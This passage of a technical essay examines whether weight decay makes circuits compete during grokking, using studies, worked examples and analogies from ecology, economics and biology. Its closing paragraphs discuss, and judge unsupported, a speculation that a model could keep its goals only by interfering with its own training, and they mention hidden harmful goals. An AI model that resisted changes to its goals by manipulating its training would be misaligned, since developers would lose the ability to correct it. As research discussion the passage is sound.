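To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues translated intermediate states into words and replaced one state at a time to see whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers retrieved the linking entity (Bo in the example), and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The linking entity was already present when grokking began, but it had little effect on the answer until later. Before grokking, the network apparently memorized most conclusions directly.

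Wang and colleagues compare the circuits by counting the facts each must store. The training data for the network they examined contained about 342,000 conclusions, nine for every basic fact available for combination. A memorizing circuit must store these and the 40,000 basic facts, about 382,000 items in all. The generalizing circuit needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one for each step, or 80,000 items.

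This count explains why the number of examples mattered little in their experiments. The network generalized faster when there were more conclusions per basic fact, but adding entities at a fixed ratio made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical data size and propose a critical data distribution instead. The two ideas are compatible if the parameter norm that the generalizing circuit needs depends on the task. Unlike the circuit for modular addition, the generalizing circuit here must store more when there are more entities, so the norm it needs grows along with the norm needed for memorization.

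The network generalized sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker decay. This agrees with the efficiency account, but explanations that don't involve competing circuits predict it too, and Wang and colleagues report only accuracy for these runs. They also used a count of stored facts in place of parameter norm, which they did not measure for either circuit.

Even after 2 million steps, the generalizing circuit couldn't combine basic facts that were never used in any training conclusion. Storing a second copy of such a fact in the upper layers would add to the penalty without reducing the data loss. Weight decay can favor a lower-norm way to answer the training questions, but it doesn't reward storing facts needed only for other questions. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights, the network slowly learned to combine these facts as well.

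In a further study of networks with shared weights, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the route through the linking entity forms early for facts that often appear in conclusions, and that grokking gradually brings the remaining facts into it. This looks more like many small replacements than one complete circuit replacing another. With one change to the training data, a network reached high accuracy late in training without using the linking entity at all, so delayed generalization does not prove that the expected circuit has formed. The experiments varied the data but not the strength of weight decay.

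### Pretraining on fresh text

In pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. If each text appears only once, memorizing it does little to lower the loss on later texts. The conditions for grokking, which include repeated training on the same examples, are then mostly absent.

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay helps in this setting for another reason. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps. Even without decay, loss was almost the same on held-out text as on training text, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. But decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss.

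They attribute this to a higher effective learning rate, defined here as the learning rate divided by the parameter norm. Weight decay raises it by keeping the norm small. To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate throughout to match the effective learning rate of the model with decay. The two models had the same loss curve, but only when trained with 32-bit numbers. In a common 16-bit format, the run without decay became unstable, so weight decay was still useful there.

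This is strong evidence that the benefit for training loss doesn't require a penalty on inefficient circuits. Two models with the same loss could still contain different circuits, and the study did not check for this.

The same researchers trained image classifiers on between 10,000 and 5 million images for a fixed number of steps. With small training sets, which the classifiers saw hundreds of times, weight decay improved accuracy on unseen images, but the classifiers still fit every training image. Better generalization therefore doesn't show that weight decay has removed memorization.

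### Pretraining on repeated text

Recent work on scarce data is closer to the conditions of grokking. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual λ of 0.1, the loss on held-out text eventually rose as they added repetitions or weights. When they tuned the learning rate, the number of repetitions and λ together, larger models consistently had lower loss.

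| Weights in the model | Best λ | Best learning rate | Maximum shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.32% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The best λ rises with model size, but the shrinkage per step does not rise steadily, because the larger models also used a lower learning rate.

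The best decay also depends on how the model will be used. When Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of many separately trained models, they estimated that the best result would come from training each one with weaker decay and more repetitions of the data. They suggest that more overfitted models may learn different features of the data, which helps when their outputs are combined.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimated the cost of repetition from hundreds of models with up to 1 billion weights. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating the data adds

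P × R × N/U

to the loss on held-out text, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of weights and U the number of different tokens. The coefficient P measures how strongly the model overfits. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced P by about 70 percent. Under their formula, the stronger decay becomes the better choice only above a certain amount of computation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also finds that a formula in which model size and data interact fits better than the standard one, and studies weight decay together with random masking as ways to limit overfitting.

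These results agree with the idea that decay penalizes memorization more heavily, but the studies measured performance and did not identify circuits. Lovelace and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed when they changed λ, so the effective learning rate probably changed too. Matching the effective learning rate across runs, as D'Angelo and colleagues did for fresh text, would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could also add random strings to the repeated text, to serve the same purpose as the wrong answers that Doshi and colleagues used. If strong decay removed the memorization of these strings while the model still predicted ordinary text well, that would be more direct evidence than a lower loss.

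### Efficiency when circuits share weights

Even if researchers could locate the relevant circuits in a language model, they would have trouble comparing how efficient the circuits are. Varma and colleagues compare circuits that can each answer all the training examples, but in a language model, one mechanism may help close brackets and another may help complete names. Each raises the correct logit only for certain tokens, so its average effect depends on how common those tokens are in the training text.

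Shared weights also make a circuit's norm ambiguous. Suppose two circuits use a common layer with a squared norm of 3 and have separate parts with squared norms of 1 and 2. The full circuits have squared norms of 4 and 5, so the second is 25 percent larger. But if the common layer is already there for other reasons, adding one of the circuits increases the total squared norm by only 1 or 2, so the second adds twice as much as the first.

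With an L2 penalty, removing such a circuit still lowers the total loss if, after the rest of the network has adjusted, the data loss rises by less than λ/2 for each unit of squared norm saved. The rise in data loss and the norm saved both depend on what else the network contains, so comparing separate networks that only memorize or only generalize, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition, would not measure them.

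## Is this competition among parts or arbitration by a global penalty?

Someone who says that circuits compete under weight decay may be making any of four claims:

- Displacement: when one circuit grows, another shrinks as a result.
- Selection: a circuit lasts or fades because of its own properties, such as its efficiency.
- Differing interests: the same change can be good for one circuit and bad for another.
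- Gain at the network's expense: a circuit can grow while the network as a whole does worse.

The rival view, arbitration, is that the total loss alone determines everything, and that circuits grow or shrink as a by-product. Arbitration is compatible with displacement and selection but conflicts with the other two claims.

### One falling total

The argument for arbitration begins with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If T is the total loss, each weight w moves at the rate −∂T/∂w, so the total loss changes at the rate

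dT/dt = −Σ (∂T/∂w)²

Each weight adds one term to this sum, and no term raises the total loss, T, so the sum can never be positive. When a memorizing circuit shrinks and a generalizing one grows, both changes lower T. The L2 penalty also has one term per weight and none for circuits, so the result is the same however a researcher divides the network into circuits.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that when λ is very small, the network first takes almost the same path as it would without decay, until it reaches a connected set of solutions that locally minimize the data loss. After a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift along this set, always in the direction along the set that reduces the norm fastest.

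In one of their experiments, this drift could easily be mistaken for competition. The task was to fill in the missing half of a 20-by-20 table built from three underlying patterns, and the model had room for ten. All ten patterns soon became strong, and the model fitted the known entries while getting the missing ones wrong. Much later, seven patterns faded towards zero and the other three approached their true strengths. The theorem involves only one point moving towards a smaller norm, although a plot of the ten strengths might suggest that three patterns had beaten seven.

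*The Geometry of Grokking* independently reached a very similar result for squared error. Near an exact fit, the gradient of the data loss becomes perpendicular to the set of fitted solutions. The gradient holds the network near this set, while weight decay moves the network along it. In small networks that learned modular addition, the actual updates were most closely aligned with the predicted direction during grokking.

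The same paper also simulated grokking on addition modulo 37 without any training error. At each step, the simulation used the smallest output layer that fitted the training answers exactly, and changed only the embedding, so as to reduce

λ × (squared norm of the embedding + squared norm of the output layer)

Accuracy on unseen sums was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. The embedding also developed the circles of the trigonometric method. This is the strongest piece of evidence for arbitration, because the formula has no term for a memorizing or a generalizing circuit and still reproduces both the delay and the kind of solution found.

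### Limits of the argument

Boursier and colleagues' theorem assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay. That excludes cross-entropy on data the network can fit perfectly, which is the setting of most grokking experiments. The theorem also excludes ReLU neurons, although a ReLU network showed the same two phases in one of their experiments. The drift may stop at a solution whose norm is smallest only among nearby solutions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the most efficient circuit wins. It also doesn't guarantee that a smaller norm improves generalization.

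Real training takes steps of finite size. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηh). If ηh is greater than 2, the step overshoots so far that the total loss rises.

AdamW is a more serious complication. Ignoring momentum and the tiny constant ε, it changes a weight with gradient G by

−η(G/√v + λw) = −(η/√v)(G + λ√v·w)

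where v is the running average of the squared gradient. The second form shows that each weight moves as if it had an L2 penalty of its own, with strength λ√v. At any one moment, all the weights are still descending a single function, but the function changes as the gradients do.

AdamW can therefore raise the total loss when that total includes an ordinary L2 penalty. In the two-circuit example, the total is lowest, at 0.037, when the circuits have strengths of 0.74 and 0.19. If training continued from there with AdamW, the strengths could move to about 0.67 and 0.33, raising the total to 0.044.

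Whether decay makes the network worse depends on the measure. Suppose that only the less efficient circuit is present and that it fits the target exactly, at a strength of 1. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. Decay then weakens the circuit to 0.714, which raises the data loss from zero to 0.041 but lowers the total loss to 0.143. Accuracy on unseen examples is not part of the total loss. In ungrokking, that accuracy collapses while training, according to Varma and colleagues' explanation, is still moving towards a lower total loss.

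### Displacement and removal experiments

Displacement is the best supported of the four claims. It follows from the shared gradient in the two-circuit example, but most of the evidence for real networks is observational. Merrill and colleagues thought it likely that their small group of neurons became dominant because its norm grew, but they didn't intervene to test this.

A direct test would be to remove one circuit, keep training, and see whether the other recovers. In the two-circuit example, removing the more efficient circuit lets the other grow back from 0.19 to 0.71. If each circuit decayed on its own schedule, removing one would not affect the other.

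Nobody seems to have published this test for a memorizing and a generalizing circuit under weight decay. Nanda and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues deleted parts of trained networks but did not train them further, so their results show what the remaining weights compute, not whether those weights would have grown. Ding and colleagues came closer by removing frequencies before training and found that others grew, but all of those frequencies could contribute to generalization. Singh and colleagues found that blocking in-context learning hardly changed when the strategy that normally replaces it developed. This is evidence against the earlier strategy holding back the later one, though the listed settings included no weight decay.

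*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports something close to a removal experiment in a much simpler system. The researchers trained networks with two parallel pathways and froze the weights of one pathway for 15 epochs. Freezing it at the start of training changed which features each pathway learned, and the effect was larger in deeper networks. Freezing it from epoch 100 to 115 had no effect. This suggests that early in training, one pathway's progress affects what is left for the other to learn. However, the experiment was not about weight decay, and a frozen pathway still contributes to the output, unlike a deleted one.

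The test would need care in a grokked network, because blocking the key frequencies would bring back the training error and the network would presumably memorize again, whatever had happened before. The researchers would have to track the old memorizing weights to see whether those grew back or new ones took over. The reverse experiment may be more informative. In it, the researchers would remove as much memorization as possible during the long plateau, keep it from returning, and see whether the generalizing circuit grows faster.

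Even a clear result would establish only displacement, because arbitration predicts it too. If two circuits help lower the same data loss, removing one leaves more error for the other to reduce.

Efficiency only partly determines whether a circuit survives. Survival also depends on which competing circuits are present, how strong the circuit was at the start and how many training examples there are.

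### The form of the constraint

Neuroscientists faced a similar question about synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In many models of development, a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together. Left alone, synapses would grow without limit, so modelers often hold the total strength of a cell's inputs constant. *The Role of Constraints in Hebbian Learning* (Miller and MacKay, 1994) showed that the outcome depends on how the model enforces this total.

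If a cell has two inputs of strengths 0.6 and 0.4, and each grows at a rate equal to its own strength plus half the other's, their growth rates are 0.8 and 0.7. The model has to cancel this combined growth of 1.5 to keep the total strength at 1.

| How the model cancels the growth | Net change in the first input | Net change in the second input | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the same amount (0.75) from each | +0.05 | −0.05 | 1 and 0 |
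| Subtract in proportion to strength (0.9 and 0.6) | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both rows use the same growth rule, starting strengths and fixed total. Subtracting the same amount from each input leaves the stronger input with the whole total, while subtracting in proportion to strength makes the two equal. A limited total is therefore not enough to make one part eliminate another.

Weight decay also shrinks weights in proportion to their size, but it doesn't hold a total constant unless researchers fix the norm too, as Truong and colleagues did. However, the penalty on a circuit with two weights in a chain is proportional to the circuit's strength, so each unit of strength adds the same penalty, as in the first row. This also helps explain why circuits with one layer of weights can each contribute, while deeper ones tend to exclude each other. The comparison goes no further, because synapses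 in these models strengthen through correlated activity rather than by reducing an error.

The exact penalty matters too. Merrill and colleagues wrote theirs as λ times the norm, without squaring it, though this may just be loose notation. Taken literally, this penalty would make each weight decay at a rate of λ divided by the norm of the whole network. One circuit's growth would then slow the decay of all the others, which is the opposite of competition for norm.

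### One system, two descriptions

Ecologists say that species compete whenever they deplete a resource they all need, even without intent or any other interaction. By that standard, circuits that reduce the same training error compete.

A falling total loss does not count against this. Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, revisit a model of competing consumers that Robert MacArthur developed around 1970. If resources recover quickly, each population N changes at the rate

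dNᵢ/dt = −eᵢNᵢ ∂Q/∂Nᵢ

where eᵢ is a positive constant. Q adds up the squares of the unused supplies of the resources, with suitable weightings, and the upkeep costs of all the populations. It falls until the populations stop changing, even if some of them die out on the way.

The example of circuits with two weights each has exactly this form. Written in terms of the circuits' strengths, the total loss is

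T = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (λ/c₁)w₁ + (λ/c₂)w₂

and each strength changes at the rate −2cᵢwᵢ ∂T/∂wᵢ. The remaining error takes the place of the unused supply, and weight decay supplies the upkeep cost. So the same equations describe a textbook case of competition and the descent of a single function.

Not every ecosystem has such a function. Marsland and colleagues show that one exists if the species affect each other symmetrically, in suitable units, and *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) gives the same condition. A predator and its prey do not meet this condition, because the predator benefits from the prey but harms it. Gradient flow always meets it, because the second derivative ∂²T/∂u∂v is the same in either order of differentiation. Under a single total loss, then, two circuits that differ only in strength can hinder or help each other, but neither can exploit the other.

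Conversely, *Constrained optimization as ecological dynamics with applications to random quadratic programming* (2018) shows that a large class of ordinary optimization problems can be rewritten as MacArthur's model. *Machine Learning as Ecology* (2019) does something similar for support vector machines, which separate two categories of data with the widest possible gap. It treats the data points as species, which doesn't imply that they have interests. Similar points interact more strongly, and the points near the boundary survive.

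Economics has a more familiar version of the same equivalence. Suppose a planner needs one unit of output in total from two factories, and producing w units costs ½w² in the first and 2w² in the second. The cheapest plan assigns 0.8 units to the first and 0.2 to the second, so that a little more output would cost the same in either. The planner could instead offer a price of 0.8 per unit and let each factory maximize its own profit. Each would expand until the cost per unit of a little more output reached the price, and they would again produce 0.8 and 0.2 units.

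These are also the strengths that the circuits in the two-circuit example approach as λ becomes very small. Their costs there are λ times those of the factories, and the shared gradient, g, acts as the price. Both g and λ shrink towards zero, but g/λ approaches 0.8. That is why circuits can still affect each other when the training error has practically vanished, as in the simulation on addition modulo 37. (This is a price paid for output. The norm price that weight decay charges is a separate quantity and stays fixed.)

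We cannot tell from a record of how circuits grow and shrink whether they compete with one another or a global penalty arbitrates among them, just as we could not tell from factories' output whether a planner or a market determined it.

The equivalence does not hold for circuits with three or more weights in a chain, because the weight-decay penalty per unit of strength falls as such a circuit grows. If a factory's unit costs fell in the same way, then at any fixed price it would maximize profit by either closing or expanding without end, so no price would lead to the planner's solution.

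### Conflict in biology

Biologists have a stricter notion of competition among parts than competition for resources. Suppose a gene variant gets into 90 percent of a carrier's sperm instead of the usual 50 percent, but reduces his fertility by 20 percent. The number of offspring who inherit the variant is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the total an unaffected male would have, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary variant. The variant therefore spreads even though its carriers have fewer offspring.

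This fits the philosopher Samir Okasha's definition of an outlaw as a gene that has a transmission advantage over others in the same organism without increasing the organism's fitness. *The Meaning of Intragenomic Conflict* (Gardner and Ubeda, 2017) quotes this definition.

Gardner and Ubeda consider this too narrow because it leaves out conflicts that arise from selection between organisms. In their account, two genes are in conflict if selection on them favors different versions of the same trait. They determine what selection favors using inclusive fitness, which weights effects on relatives by how likely those relatives are to carry copies of the gene.

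For example, a male may help siblings who share only his mother. A gene on his X chromosome came from her, so each sibling has a 50 percent chance of carrying a copy. A gene on most other chromosomes came from her only half the time, so the chance is 25 percent. If helping lowers his fitness by 0.4 units for every unit his siblings gain, selection on the X-linked gene favors helping, while selection on the other gene opposes it. This counts as conflict even if the organism as a whole loses nothing.

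They also reject a definition that counts any case in which the spread of one gene creates the conditions for another with the opposite effect to spread. They consider it too broad because it includes ordinary fine-tuning, which is also common in neural networks. For example, Doshi and colleagues found irregular neurons that cancel noise from the regular ones. These neurons work against the regular ones in one sense, but together the two groups produce a better answer.

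### What a conflict between circuits would take

Two circuits would have differing interests in this sense only if training favored a change for one and opposed the same change for the other. That cannot happen with one total loss, because a change has a single effect on that loss and every weight follows the slope of the same function. AdamW gives the weights different effective penalties, but it doesn't give circuits separate objectives.

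If a circuit's interest is defined as its own size, displacement always involves a conflict of interest, but only because of the definition. Selection favors genes that leave more copies, but gradient descent does not favor large circuits in the same way. It stops enlarging a circuit once the extra norm would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the data loss. Circuits also leave no copies, so it is doubtful that "levels of selection" applies to them at all.

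Weight decay also makes it harder for a circuit to gain at the network's expense. Idle weights shrink, so a circuit lasts only if it keeps reducing the data loss by enough to offset its decay, and a circuit that does this helps lower the total loss.

The closest thing to an exception is a circuit that lasts because it was there first. In an example with two chains of three weights and λ = 0.1, if the less efficient chain (c = 1) is established, the total loss is 0.145 and a small rival with c = 2 shrinks to nothing, even though the total loss would be 0.092 if the rival could replace it. But removing the established circuit without a replacement would raise the total loss to 0.5. The circuit still helps the network as it stands, so it is more like an outdated technology that is hard to replace than an outlaw gene.

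Parts of a network could come into real conflict if they learned from different objectives, since an update could then improve one objective and worsen another. A circuit might also influence its own gradients by making the rest of the network depend on it, as in Holly Elmore's speculative comparison with selfish genes. But the weights that create this dependence would be subject to the same total loss, so gradient descent would tend to remove them if a small step toward removing them lowered that loss. The grokking experiments show no sign of this kind of influence.

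It is also unclear what counts as a part. Gardner and Ubeda define a gene as a physical piece of nucleic acid, and a gene does not gradually turn into its rival. Researchers decide where a circuit begins and ends, however, and Doshi and colleagues concluded that memorizing neurons can become generalizing ones. If a neuron's weights change function without ever shrinking to zero, the same neuron has moved from one circuit to the other.

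A small calculation shows how much depends on the division. Take two equally efficient circuits, each with a norm of 1 at strength 1. Described by their strengths, each one's growth reduces the shared gradient for the other. Now describe the same network by the sum of the strengths, s, and their difference, d:

ds/dt = 2(1 − s) − λs

dd/dt = −λd

The sum and the difference evolve independently, with the sum fitting the data and the difference decaying. The L2 penalty has the same form in both descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer one. In real networks, neurons and layers make some divisions more natural than others, but any claim that circuits compete depends on how we separate them.

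The distinction between competition and conflict also matters for a speculation in AI safety. If weight decay simplifies whatever it can without raising the training loss, it might gradually replace a model's learned goals with ones that take less norm to represent. A model might lose a hidden harmful goal this way, and a well-aligned model might drift towards a crude substitute for what its developers intended. If the speculation is right, a model could prevent this only by interfering with its own training.

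The only mechanisms the first part needs are displacement and selection, which do occur in small networks. But it also assumes that goals behave like circuits for modular addition and that a goal with a smaller norm is simpler in the relevant sense, and no experiment has shown either. The idea that a model protects its goals would also require a circuit that controls its own gradients, and neither the theory of weight decay nor the grokking experiments provide evidence of one.
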